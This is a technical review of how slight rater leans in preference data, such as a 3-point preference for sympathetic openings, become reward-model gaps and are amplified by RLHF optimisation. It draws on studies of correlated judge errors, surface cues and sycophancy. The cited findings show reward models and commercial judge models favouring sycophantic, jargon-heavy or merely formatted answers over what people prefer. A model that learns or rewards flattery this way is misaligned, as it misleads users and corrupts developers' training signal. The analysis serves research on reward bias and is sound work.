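The errors of judge models are highly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.44 among nine models from seven families on preference pairs, which makes them worth about two independent judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were also worth only about two independent judges on language inference questions.

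Even highly accurate judges can make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies that were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. These studies count errors of every kind, including those on hard questions, so they do not establish that judges favour any particular response pattern.

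### Agreement checks and majority votes

Developers often use agreement between raters as a sign of label quality. Two independent raters with no lean agree on an evenly matched pair 50% of the time. If each prefers the sympathetic answer 53% of the time, they agree 50.2% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²), so the lean makes the labels look very slightly more reliable. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, allows for this by treating agreement as possible evidence of either a correct label or a shared bias.

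Majority voting can enlarge the lean. Suppose five independent raters judge each evenly matched pair, each with a 0.53 probability of preferring sympathy, and the developer keeps only the majority verdict. Sympathy wins with three, four or five votes:

10 × 0.53³ × 0.47² + 5 × 0.53⁴ × 0.47 + 0.53⁵ ≈ 0.556.

Taking the majority of five votes has increased the lean from 3 points to 5.6, and the fitted reward difference from 0.12 to 0.23. If the developer had kept the votes as separate labels, the preference for sympathy would have stayed at 53%. Grouping the raters differently changes little. If the strained fifth of raters had their own panels, the majority would favour sympathy in 55.3% of pairs.

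Majority voting amplifies whichever preference most raters share, which is useful when that preference is right. Suppose the blunt answer is better and unstrained raters prefer it 70% of the time. If a lean toward sympathy lowers that to 67% for a single rater, a majority of five still prefers the blunt answer about 80% of the time. *Odds Law* shows that the votes of large panels converge on the right answer unless shared circumstances push the voters below an even chance of being right. Voting therefore protects clear preferences from a small lean but increases its effect on close ones. With the same lean on an evenly matched pair, a majority of 101 raters would favour sympathy about 73% of the time.

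Filtering for strong agreement increases the preference further, because it discards the votes that were the best evidence that the answers were evenly matched. If the developer discards every pair on which the five raters split three to two, the sympathetic answer wins about 60% of the remaining pairs. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, it wins 65%, and the reward difference is 0.60, five times the original.

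Unanimity among judge models is also weaker evidence than it looks. On one language-inference dataset, Kohli found that 9.1% of the nine judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges were independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

A low correlation between judges' votes doesn't guarantee that the majority is right either. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of pairs, choosing pairs where the judges most swayed by answer order already disagreed with the original label. The majority was then wrong on nearly all the reversed pairs. Yet the measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, so a developer who checked only that number would have thought the panel had improved.

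Testing the reward model on labels withheld from training does not reveal the shift if the same raters made those labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the test labels then contain the same shift, so a reward model that has learned to favour sympathy can score better than one that has not.

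## When does the reward model learn the shift?

A lean in the labels becomes a reward gap only if the reward model can learn it from the text. The model receives a prompt, two answers and a label, but no information about the rater's mood, vendor or earlier assignments. If strained raters produce a fifth of the labels and lean by 15 points, the model can't identify their labels, so at best it can fit the overall rate of 53%. Even that requires a pattern in the text that marks the answers that won slightly too often, a way to recognise the prompts where this happened, and enough mixed pairs to distinguish the lean from chance.

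### A pattern in the text

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect a reward model to learn this shift because strained raters would keep choosing answers with the same words and conversational moves. A phrase like "That sounds really stressful" is easy for the model to detect. If each strained rater instead favoured whichever answer echoed their own life, the labels would still shift, but the winning answers would have nothing in common, and the reward model would treat the shift as random error.

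*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models that grade answers on a rubric and then fit a coefficient to each grade, which limits the patterns they can learn. Such a model has less capacity to learn a bias that depends on something outside the rubric. But the rubric included sycophancy, and the model learned a bias toward it. The fitted coefficient was positive, even though the labels came from a language model following a written constitution that discourages sycophancy. An ordinary reward model has no rubric to limit it, so a large network that reads the whole answer can probably represent any of the leans discussed so far.

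A model can learn the pattern even if raters do not favour it for its own sake. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which training comes to rely on an irrelevant feature. The paper analyses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The reward in DPO is implicit in how far training has raised an answer's probability relative to the reference policy. The direct route is the one in the worked example, where the feature appears more often in winning answers than in losing ones. The indirect route can occur when the feature tends to accompany real quality. If sympathetic answers also tend to give better advice, and the model measures the quality of advice imperfectly, it can attribute some of that quality to sympathy.

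Collecting more comparisons from the same distribution does not prevent either route, just as it does not remove the shift itself. The proof covers simplified models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, and it applies to large networks only by analogy.

The reward model can also misassign credit in the other direction. Sympathetic answers are often longer, so the model might attribute part of the 0.12 to length. It would then give that part of the bonus to long answers on every kind of prompt, and a test that only added or removed a sympathetic opening would not detect this.

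### Concentrated in one class or spread over all prompts

The figure of 0.12 is for a model that fits one pair perfectly. When one model has to fit many pairs, where the lean ends up depends on how finely it can distinguish kinds of prompts.

Suppose first that the reward model can distinguish questions asked by people in distress from all other prompts. It can then add a bonus for sympathy on those questions alone. The other 98% of prompts do not affect that bonus, so the distress questions keep their full gap of 0.12 even though they make up only 2% of prompts.

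Now suppose the model has a single coefficient for sympathy and must use it everywhere. If raters have no lean outside the class, the best coefficient is roughly an average over all mixed pairs:

0.02 × 0.12 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.0024.

An otherwise even pair would move from 50% to 50.06% on every kind of prompt. A model that can recognise only emotional questions in general falls in between. If these make up 10% of prompts, the bonus on them is 0.12 × 2/10, or 0.024.

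| Prompts the model can separate from the rest | Share of all prompts | Gap on these prompts | Gap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from people in distress | 2% | 0.12 | 0 |
| All emotional questions | 10% | 0.024 | 0 |
| None, so one coefficient serves all prompts | 100% | 0.0024 | – |

The average gap over all prompts is 0.0024 in every row. A developer who looked only at that average could not tell whether the reward model had learned a negligible bonus on every prompt or a bonus fifty times as large on one prompt in fifty.

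The calculation assumes that every mixed pair has equal weight and that mixed pairs are equally frequent inside and outside the class. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. In logistic regression, a pair has weight P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that one answer is preferred to the other. The weight is 0.25 when P is 50% but only 0.09 when P is 90%. If the model predicted 50% for the mixed pairs in the class and 90% for one answer in all the others, the single coefficient would be about 0.0064.

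Unequal frequency can matter much more. Suppose sympathetic openings appear in 5% of answers to people in distress but in only 0.1% of other answers, such as those explaining how to convert miles to kilometres. The class then supplies about half of all mixed pairs, and the single coefficient is about 0.06. A pattern that rarely occurs outside the class almost identifies the class, so the model could learn half of the lean without detecting distress at all. It would then also give a bonus of 0.06 to an answer that opens with sympathy on a tax question.

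A language model can presumably distinguish a distressed user from one asking about tax. Whether training uses this distinction also depends on the amount of evidence for it. With 190 mixed pairs in the class, the standard error of a separate bonus is about 2/√190, or 0.15, which is larger than the lean. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the standard error falls to about 0.015, and the data clearly favour treating the class differently.

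### Why the starting point matters

The worked example starts from an even match, where a given change in probability has the least effect on the fitted reward. At a starting probability P, a small change in probability changes the log-odds by about 1/(P(1 − P)) times as much. The multiplier is 4 at 0.50, 11 at 0.90 and 26 at 0.96. The last column of the table adds random label flips at a rate of 10%, using the formula for random error from the previous section.

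| Shift in probability | Change in reward difference | The same shift with 10% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 0.96 → 0.99 | 1.42 | 0.23 |

Raising a preference from 0.96 to 0.99 takes a change in reward twelve times as large as raising it from 0.50 to 0.53. The fit near 0.99 depends on very few labels, since the share of raters who choose the other answer falls from 4% to 1%. Random label flips remove most of the difference between the two reward changes, because with a 10% flip rate no recorded preference can exceed 0.90. Real labels contain plenty of error, so shifts on pairs where nearly all raters agree probably have less effect than the middle column suggests.

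The table uses a constant 3-point change in probability. If strain instead adds a fixed 0.12 to the reward, as in the worked example, a probability of 96% rises only to 96.4%.

A change in one preference can affect comparisons that no rater ever made. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider three options, i, j and k. Raters compare i with k and k with j, and the Bradley-Terry model infers the preference between i and j. Since reward differences add, the odds multiply:

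P(i over j)/P(j over i) = [P(i over k)/P(k over i)] × [P(k over j)/P(j over k)].

Suppose raters prefer i to k 96% of the time and k to j 4% of the time. The odds are 24 and 1/24, so the model predicts an even split between i and j. If a lean raises the first preference to 99%, its odds become 99. The predicted odds of i over j are then 99/24, which is a preference of about 80%. The 3-point shift between i and k has moved the prediction for i and j, which nobody compared, by about 30 points. If both preferences had started at 50%, the same shift would have moved that prediction by only 3 points.

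In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli, a dataset puts the two preferences at 0.99 and 0.02. Two trained models reproduce the second exactly but learn 0.9999 and 0.9801 for the first, a deviation of 1% either way. One then gives i about an even chance against j, and the other makes i a heavy favourite. (The paper gives 0.96 for the favourite, though its formula gives about 0.995.)

Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for this sensitivity in a trained language model. They created synthetic preferences about dogs, cats and birds, in which the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. They varied how often the second beat the third, from 0 to 100% in 5-point steps, and included no comparisons of the first and third. They trained Llama 3 8B on each dataset three times with DPO and queried each model for its preference 200 times. Learned preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 over comparatively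 small changes in the data.

Some of the large swings occurred outside the regions where the theory predicts high sensitivity. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that existing biases in the language model and optimisation difficulties may explain this. The experiment supports the general claim that the response to a shift can be steep and uneven. It is little help in predicting the response to a 3-point shift on one kind of question, and the trained systems were chatbots rather than reward models.

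### Cues that predict the label

Small preference shifts can enter a dataset through the answers as well as through the raters. Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers could do without raters by taking two language models from the same family and always labelling the larger model's answer as preferred. They called this the delta learning hypothesis. It assumes that the larger model usually writes the better answer and that training picks up this difference in quality.

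Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that the two models also differ in habits unrelated to quality, such as how often they use bold text. Since the same model wrote every preferred answer, any such habit predicts the label. Let p_c be the share of the preferred model's answers with some feature, and p_r the share of the other model's. Someone who saw only that feature could guess the label by choosing the answer that has it, and tossing a coin when both or neither do. With the feature's direction chosen so that it helps, the guess is right with probability

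Acc = ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 60% of answers and the smaller one in 20%, bullet points alone predict the label 70% of the time. This accuracy does not depend on the number of pairs.

In the worked example, the formula gives an Acc of only 50.3%, even though the lean toward sympathetic answers is 3 points. Within the class, 9.5% of pairs are mixed, and the sympathetic answer wins 53% of those, so sympathy appears in about 5.3% of preferred answers and 4.7% of rejected ones. Most pairs contain no sympathetic opening, so nearly all the guesses are random. This low accuracy across all pairs is compatible with a reward gap of 0.12.

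Curci and colleagues then prove that the same formula holds within any group of prompts, with p_c and p_r measured inside the group. Opposite leans in different groups can therefore cancel out across the whole dataset while remaining within each group. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its maths answers and 30% of its coding answers, the smaller model does the reverse, and the dataset is split equally between maths and coding. Overall, both models use bullet points half the time, so Acc is 50%. But Acc is 70% within maths, where bullet points indicate the larger model's answer, and also 70% within coding, where they indicate the smaller model's. A reward model that can tell maths from coding can exploit both cues. In the distress example, a preference for bluntness on other prompts could hide the lean towards sympathy in a check of the whole dataset, but the lean would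 remain among the distress prompts.

Surface cues differ by kind of task in at least one well-known collection of preferences. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for such cues in the six parts of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In the Focus part, the dominant cues were length and formatting, which were associated with rejected answers. In the Safety part, the strongest cue was apologetic refusals, with an odds ratio of 161. In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate features was significant. These pairs are for testing reward models rather than training them, and the odds ratio of 161 is far larger than the 1.13 in the worked example.

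To see what such cues do in training, Curci and colleagues reused the prompts from an existing dataset for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Many models had written the original answers, and a judge model had ranked them. For each new dataset, the researchers had one pair of models from the Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families write the answers, and labelled these by model size. They then trained small chatbots on the data with DPO. OLMo 2 1B improved by an average of 4.80 percentage points on four benchmarks when trained on the original data, but lost 0.14 points on average with the single-pair datasets. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better with the original data.

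Length was the obvious cue in some of the pairs. The preferred answer was longer in about 82% of the Qwen comparisons and 87% of the Gemma comparisons, against 55% in the original data. It was longer in slightly less than half of the OLMo comparisons, yet those datasets also gave poor results.

Curci and colleagues therefore tested formatting. They reduced each answer to counts and indicators of features such as bold text and hash signs, leaving out length, and trained a simple classifier to separate preferred from rejected answers to grade-school maths problems. The classifier had no information about whether the maths was right. Its AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random preferred answer above a random rejected one, which is 50% for guessing. The AUROC was 83% for a pair of OLMo models whose answers differed little in length, and 100% for a second pair, chosen to show how extreme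 the problem can become.

The chatbots' training records support the same conclusion. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the preferred answer first. It was higher with single pairs than with the other kind of data, a difference of about 27%, although benchmark results were worse. Curci and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were learning to recognise the larger model's style. Higher reward accuracy alone would be weak evidence for this, since answers from two fixed models may also differ more clearly in quality than answers from a varied pool. But a clearer difference in quality less easily explains why higher accuracy came with worse benchmark results. Nobody altered the formatting and retrained the chatbots, however, and Curci and colleagues acknowledge that only such an intervention would establish the cause.

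Curci and colleagues ran an indirect test. If the problem comes from using only two models to write the answers, adding more should reduce it, because the model that tends to use bold text would sometimes write the rejected answer. They drew answers from nine models, sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark performance, and preferred the answer from the higher tier. Three of the four trained chatbots improved on the single-pair average, with gains rising from 0.55 to 1.45 points, from 0.82 to 2.00, and from 0.15 to 0.54. The fourth, Mistral 7B, did not improve on average. All four remained well below the results from judge-ranked data. Even with nine models, the cue would remain for any kind of prompt on which the same model always wrote the preferred answer.

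### A few strongly biased labels

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) added controlled amounts of preference for a formatting pattern to training data. (This is not the group that measured typicality bias.) They started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs whose quality scores clearly differed and removed every example containing the pattern they were studying, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in that pattern, and labelled the answer with the pattern as preferred. After training a reward model on the mixture, they tested it on 200 new pairs that also differed only in the pattern.

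| Biased pairs added | Bold answer scores higher | List answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the 71,600 pairs, 0.14% is about 100 pairs. That was enough to raise the preference for lists from an even split to 71.5%, and ten times as many pairs raised it only 8 points more. For bold text, the first change could be due to chance with 200 test pairs, and the largest increase came between 0.35% and 0.70%. The curves for these two formatting habits differ too much to extrapolate safely to a third pattern or a much weaker preference.

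The percentages in the table are the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the patterned answer higher, by any margin. When two answers are identical apart from one pattern, no other difference can outweigh a bonus for that pattern, so a perfectly consistent bonus would produce a result of 100% whether it was 0.12 or 0.001. A result of 77.5% therefore shows that the model favours lists fairly consistently, but not how large the reward gap is.

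The added pairs are few, but the favoured answer wins all of them. In the worked example, it wins 53% of mixed pairs, which is 3 points above an even split. Winning 100% is 50 points above, a shift about 17 times as large. A hundred added pairs therefore contain 50 more wins for the favoured answer than an even split would, and it takes about 1,667 mixed pairs to produce the same excess.

Even with equal excess, the two datasets would affect a reward model differently. Let d be the bonus the model gives to the pattern, starting from zero. The hundred one-sided pairs push d upward with a force of 100(1 − σ(d)), and the 1,667 slightly biased pairs with a force of 1,667(0.53 − σ(d)). At d = 0, both forces equal 50, so training starts the same way. By the time d reaches 0.12, the force from the slightly biased pairs is zero, because the 47% of labels that went the other way balance the rest.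 The one-sided pairs still push with a force of 47. No label in that dataset goes the other way, so the bonus keeps growing until training ends or something else limits it.

Zhang and colleagues show that a reward model can learn a pattern from very few examples when those examples all agree. Their result does not imply that a 3-point lean in 1% of the data would have a similar effect.

### Weaker leans in ordinary data

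Evidence about weaker preferences comes from unaltered datasets, where cause and effect are harder to separate. Zhang and colleagues also counted patterns in a collection of 700,000 comparisons from many sources and tested FsfairX, a reward model trained on that collection. Links, for example, appear in 2.15% of preferred answers and 1.89% of rejected ones. If no pair has links in both answers, the answer with links won 2.15/(2.15 + 1.89), or 53.2%, of the pairs where only one answer had them. If some pairs have links in both, the true figure is higher.

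| Pattern | Share of mixed pairs won in the training data (at least this far from 50%) | Test pairs in which FsfairX scores the pattern higher |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 58.0% | 95.5% |
| List | 58.2% | 68.5% |
| Link | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening | 51.8% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 44.5% | 15.0% |

The model's preference leans the same way as the data for all six patterns, including three where the data's lean may be as small as 1 to 3 points. This is the closest published evidence to the worked example, and it suggests that a reward model can learn leans of about that size from a very large dataset.

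This is far from conclusive. Answers with links may have been better answers, so some of the lean toward them could be justified. The underlying language model may also have been biased before reward training. In the controlled experiment, a reward model trained on data without any bold text still favoured bold in 57.5% of test pairs. The second column again counts wins by any margin, so the rise from 53.2% to 64.5% does not mean that training enlarged the lean.

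In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison and added human judgments. They studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, they examined the pairs in which only one answer had a given feature. The structured answer won 65.5% of such pairs, and the answer with jargon won 54.4%. These preferences correspond to reward differences of 0.64 and 0.18, so the preference for jargon is about one and a half times the lean in the worked example. The jargon figure is uncertain. If only one answer had jargon in 500 of the 2,500 pairs, the standard error would be 2.2 points, half of the 4.4-point lean.

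Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested four reward models trained on the Skywork data. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to strengthen only that feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Across all features, and before any corrective retraining, their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was about 15% for structure and over 50% for jargon and vagueness. In a separate test, three commercial models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

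On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the reward model's preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training turns subtle imbalances in the data into exaggerated preferences.

Part of that exaggeration comes from counting only which answer the model scores higher, not by how much. Suppose people prefer a feature 54.4% of the time and a reward model has learned exactly the right bonus for it. When two answers differ only in that feature, the model scores the one with the feature higher every time, so its rate is 100% rather than 54.4%. The model would also disagree with the majority of three people in more than 40% of cases, because with preferences this evenly split, that majority is nearly a coin toss.

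This objection does not refute the jargon result. People disliked the rewritten jargon more than raters had in the training data, while the reward models favoured it. A model that fits its training labels accurately could easily behave this way, because jargon may accompany expertise in ordinary data, and the rewriting separated the two. Moya and colleagues describe this indirect route, which does not require the model to enlarge the lean.

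### How far the doses exceed 3 points

The studies examine leans of very different strengths. For each study, the table shows how often the favoured answer wins a mixed pair or, for length, any pair.

| Lean | Favoured answer wins | Distance from 50%, as a multiple of 3 points | Did researchers control the strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 53% | 1 | Assumed |
| Links in training data (Zhang and colleagues) | at least 53.2% | at least 1.1 | No |
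| Jargon in training data (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | 54.4% | 1.5 | No |
| List structure in training data (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | 65.5% | 5 | No |
| Length, Qwen 3 4B against 0.6B (Curci and colleagues) | 81.7% | 11 | No, it follows from the choice of models |
| Added bold or list pairs (Zhang and colleagues) | 100% | 17 | Only the number of pairs |

The controlled experiments use preference shifts many times larger than the one from 0.50 to 0.53, and the evidence on small shifts is observational. Zhang and colleagues varied how many biased pairs they added, but kept every pair completely one-sided. Xu and Kankanhalli varied the strength of the preference, but they used a toy question about animals and steps of 5 percentage points, which are larger than the entire 3-point shift.

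Other designs allow the strength of the shift to be adjusted but apply it to all prompts alike. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) injects a preference for certain formats or for long answers into a chosen share of the training labels, then tests the model on pairs with the opposite bias. At the maximum setting, every model learned the bias, exceeding 99% accuracy on the biased training data, but the dose was comparable to that of the added list pairs. *ABC-Align* (2026) uses artificial data in which each answer is a list of 20 random numbers and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. A biased teacher adds μ times a fixed direction to the weights. Setting μ to 0.12 would add 0.12 to the reward difference between two answers one unit apart in that direction, so the design could reproduce the dose in the worked example. But it applies the same μ to every comparison, and artificial numbers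 cannot show whether a language model would recognise distress.

No one seems to have run an experiment that introduces a lean of a few points on one kind of prompt, leaves the labels on other prompts alone, and measures the reward gap on both. Until someone does, we don't know where a real reward model would fall between the two calculated extremes, the full 0.12 within the class and 0.0024 everywhere.

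## How much can optimisation enlarge the shift?

Suppose the reward model has learned the full gap of 0.12 on questions from people in distress. When developers optimise the language model against this reward model, sympathetic openings become more common. The size of the increase depends mainly on how far the language model moves from its reference policy.

### The odds factor

The formula for the optimum, π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/λ), comes from a short calculation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. For one prompt, the developer looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

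Σ π(y)·r(y) − λ·Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is r(y) − λ·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ, must therefore have the same value for every answer. So ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r(y)/λ plus a constant, and exponentiating both sides gives the formula.

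The constant cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities. If shifted labels raise one answer's reward by Δr relative to another's, the odds of the model giving the first answer rather than the second grow by a factor of exp(Δr/λ). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk obtain this factor by comparing two ideal models with the same reference policy and λ, one trained on labels with the shift and one on labels without it.

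The factor can also apply to all sympathetic answers together. Suppose an answer's reward is its quality, plus Δr if it opens with sympathy, and that quality has the same distribution among sympathetic and blunt answers. Before rescaling, optimisation multiplies the total probability of the blunt answers by the average of exp(quality/λ), and that of the sympathetic answers by the same average times exp(Δr/λ). Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the two totals, so optimisation multiplies the odds of a sympathetic opening by exp(Δr/λ).

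### Why λ alone is not enough

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of λ as 0.01 to 0.1. At those values, the optimal model raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If two answers were equally likely before optimisation and raters prefer one of them 80% of the time, a model optimised at λ = 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

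In the worked example, a λ of 0.1 gives an odds factor of about 3.3. Lowering λ to 0.01 raises the factor to about 165,000, which would increase the share of answers with sympathetic openings from 5% to 99.99%. This calculation alone does not show that a 3-point lean can dominate a model's behaviour.

One problem with this conclusion is that the effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing λ by c. If a developer divides all scores by ten before training, a λ of 0.01 has the same effect as a λ of 0.1 with the original scores.

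Another problem is the distance the model would have to travel. Suppose the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Multiplying that distribution by exp(r/λ) and rescaling gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean that is higher by s²/λ. The KL divergence between the two is s²/(2λ²), so s/λ = √(2·KL). Substituting this into exp(Δr/λ) gives

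odds factor = exp((Δr/s)·√(2·KL)).

KL divergence is measured here in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. At a KL of 10 nats, an answer from the optimised model is typically about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely under that model as under the reference policy. With s = 1, a λ of 0.1 corresponds to 50 nats, and a λ of 0.01 to 5,000. In an answer of 200 tokens, 5,000 nats is 25 per token, so a typical token would have had a probability below one in 70 billion under the reference policy, which is far too low for fluent text. A system trained with λ = 0.01 must have rewards that vary much less than in the worked example, or stop training far short of the optimum, or have rewards that are not normally distributed in the upper tail.

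The distance travelled is a better guide than λ because developers can estimate it from the two models' probabilities. They would need to estimate it on questions from people in distress, since the model may move much further on other kinds of prompt.

### The worked example after one round

At a KL of 10, λ is about 0.22 and the odds of a sympathetic opening are multiplied by 1.71. Those odds start at 1 to 19, so the rate rises from 5% to 8.3%. At a KL of 50, the factor is 3.3 and the rate is 14.9%. The table also includes the smaller gaps that a less sensitive reward model might learn.

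| Reward gap in the class | What the reward model can separate | Rate at KL = 10 | Rate at KL = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Questions from people in distress | 8.3% | 14.9% |
| 0.024 | All emotional questions | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.0024 | Nothing, so one bonus serves all prompts | 5.1% | 5.1% |

A bonus of an eighth of a standard deviation has so much effect because optimisation selects answers from the upper tail of the reward distribution. Between two ordinary answers, the bonus reverses the ranking only if the blunt answer is better by less than 0.12 standard deviations, which is true of about 3.4% of mixed pairs. But at a KL of 10 the average reward rises by about 4.5 standard deviations, and moving a normal distribution up by 0.12 makes the rare answers at that level about 1.7 times as common.

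This reasoning depends on the shape of the reward distribution's tail. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if the rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, optimisation can raise the average reward by at most √(2σ²·KL), where σ measures the spread of the rewards. Normally distributed rewards reach this limit. Mroueh also cites experiments in which the reward model's scores grew roughly with the square root of the KL, which gives the normal assumption some support over the range those experiments covered. At a KL of 50, the assumption would have to hold 10 standard deviations above the mean, where no realistic sample of answers could test it.

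Other reward distributions give very different results, even with the same standard deviation (1) and KL (10). If the upper tail falls off exponentially, the rate rises only to 5.6%, because much better answers are always available and a bonus of 0.12 makes little difference among them. If rewards are spread evenly up to a ceiling, practically every answer ends up sympathetic, because only answers with the bonus can score above the ceiling. Reward models usually have no built-in maximum score, but there may be a practical limit to how good an answer to a frightened user can be.

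### Best-of-N

Choosing the best of a handful of answers moves a model much less than is assumed in these figures. Mroueh shows that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the reference policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, with equality when rewards vary continuously and no two answers tie. This bound is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and does not reach 10 nats until N is about 60,000.

The formula can greatly overstate the distance when a model has few possible answers. With two equally likely answers, the optimum is to always give the better one, which produces a KL of ln 2, or about 0.69. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses this case to show that the true KL can stay below ln 2 while the formula's value grows without limit.

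The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. In the worked example, where the bonus is 0.12, this multiplies the odds by roughly exp(0.12 × 1.77), or a little over 1.2, and raises the rate from 5% to about 6%. Increasing N from 16 to 64 raises the rate to about 6.5%.

### Repeating the shift over several rounds

Suppose developers train the model in three rounds, each starting from the previous round's model, with the same lean and another 10 nats of optimisation in each round. The odds factors multiply, so the total factor is 1.71³, or about 5.

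| After round | Odds factor so far | Answers that open with sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.71 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 2.93 | 13.4% |
| 3 | 5.01 | 21% |

If each round also rewards quality in the same way, the final model is 90 nats from the original reference policy rather than 30, because the three rounds together act like one round with λ a third as large, and the KL scales with 1/λ². A developer who measured only the KL from the latest round would see 10 nats each time.

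Repetition also provides more evidence of the lean. With 2,000 comparisons in the class, the original model produces about 190 mixed pairs. The model from round 1 would produce about 300 and the model from round 2 about 460, because sympathetic and blunt answers are paired more often as the pattern spreads. By the third round, the lean would be larger than the sampling error.

If developers instead fit one reward model to all the labels and return to the original reference policy each time, the rate stays at 8.3%.

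### When does a reward gap change behaviour?

So far, quality has had the same distribution with and without sympathy. Shapira and colleagues drop this assumption in their analysis of agreement with false beliefs. Their β is 1/λ, and the formulas here use λ. Let g be any measurable feature of an answer, such as 1 for a sympathetic opening and 0 for anything else. They prove that at the optimum

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/λ)) / E[exp(r/λ)],

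where the covariance and the average are over answers from the reference policy. The feature becomes more common exactly when answers that have it tend to have a higher exp(r/λ).

For a pattern that an answer either has or lacks, let p be its starting rate, m₁ the average of exp(r/λ) among answers with the pattern, and m₀ the average among answers without it. Then

change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

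In the worked example m₁ is 1.71 times m₀, and the formula gives a rise of 3.3 points, as before.

The term p(1 − p) explains why a model that never shows a pattern does not acquire it. Optimisation of this kind only reweights answers that the reference policy can already give. The same factor of 1.71 raises a rate of 50% to 63%, but a rate of 0.1% only to 0.17%, and zero stays at zero. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model therefore has almost no agreement to amplify if it is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. Language models give most strings some tiny probability, so an exact zero is unusual. But to go from 0.1% to 5% with a bonus of 0.12, the model would have to move about 540 nats from the reference policy.

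When optimisation is weak, exp(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ, and the change in rate is approximately p(1 − p) times the reward gap, divided by λ. Whether the rate rises or falls then depends only on which group has the higher average reward. At a KL of 10, this approximation gives a rise of 2.5 points in the worked example, compared with the exact 3.3. Shapira and colleagues prove a version of this result for many prompts, in which weak enough optimisation makes the pattern more common overall if the covariance between pattern and reward is positive on average.

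Under stronger optimisation, a few very high rewards can reverse the direction of the shift. Their counterexample uses numbers like these. Every sympathetic answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of blunt answers have a reward of 0 and the other 1% are excellent, with a reward of 3. The average reward is therefore 0.97 higher for sympathetic answers. At λ = 1, sympathetic openings rise from 5% to 10.7%. Under the stronger optimisation at λ = 0.25, they fall to 0.2%, because the model gives almost nothing except the excellent blunt answers. Sympathetic openings drop below their original 5% once λ is less than about 0.44.

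Small differences between ordinary distributions can have a similar effect. If rewards are normal in both groups, with standard deviations s₁ with sympathy and s₀ without, the logarithm of the odds factor is

Δr/λ + (s₁² − s₀²)/(2λ²).

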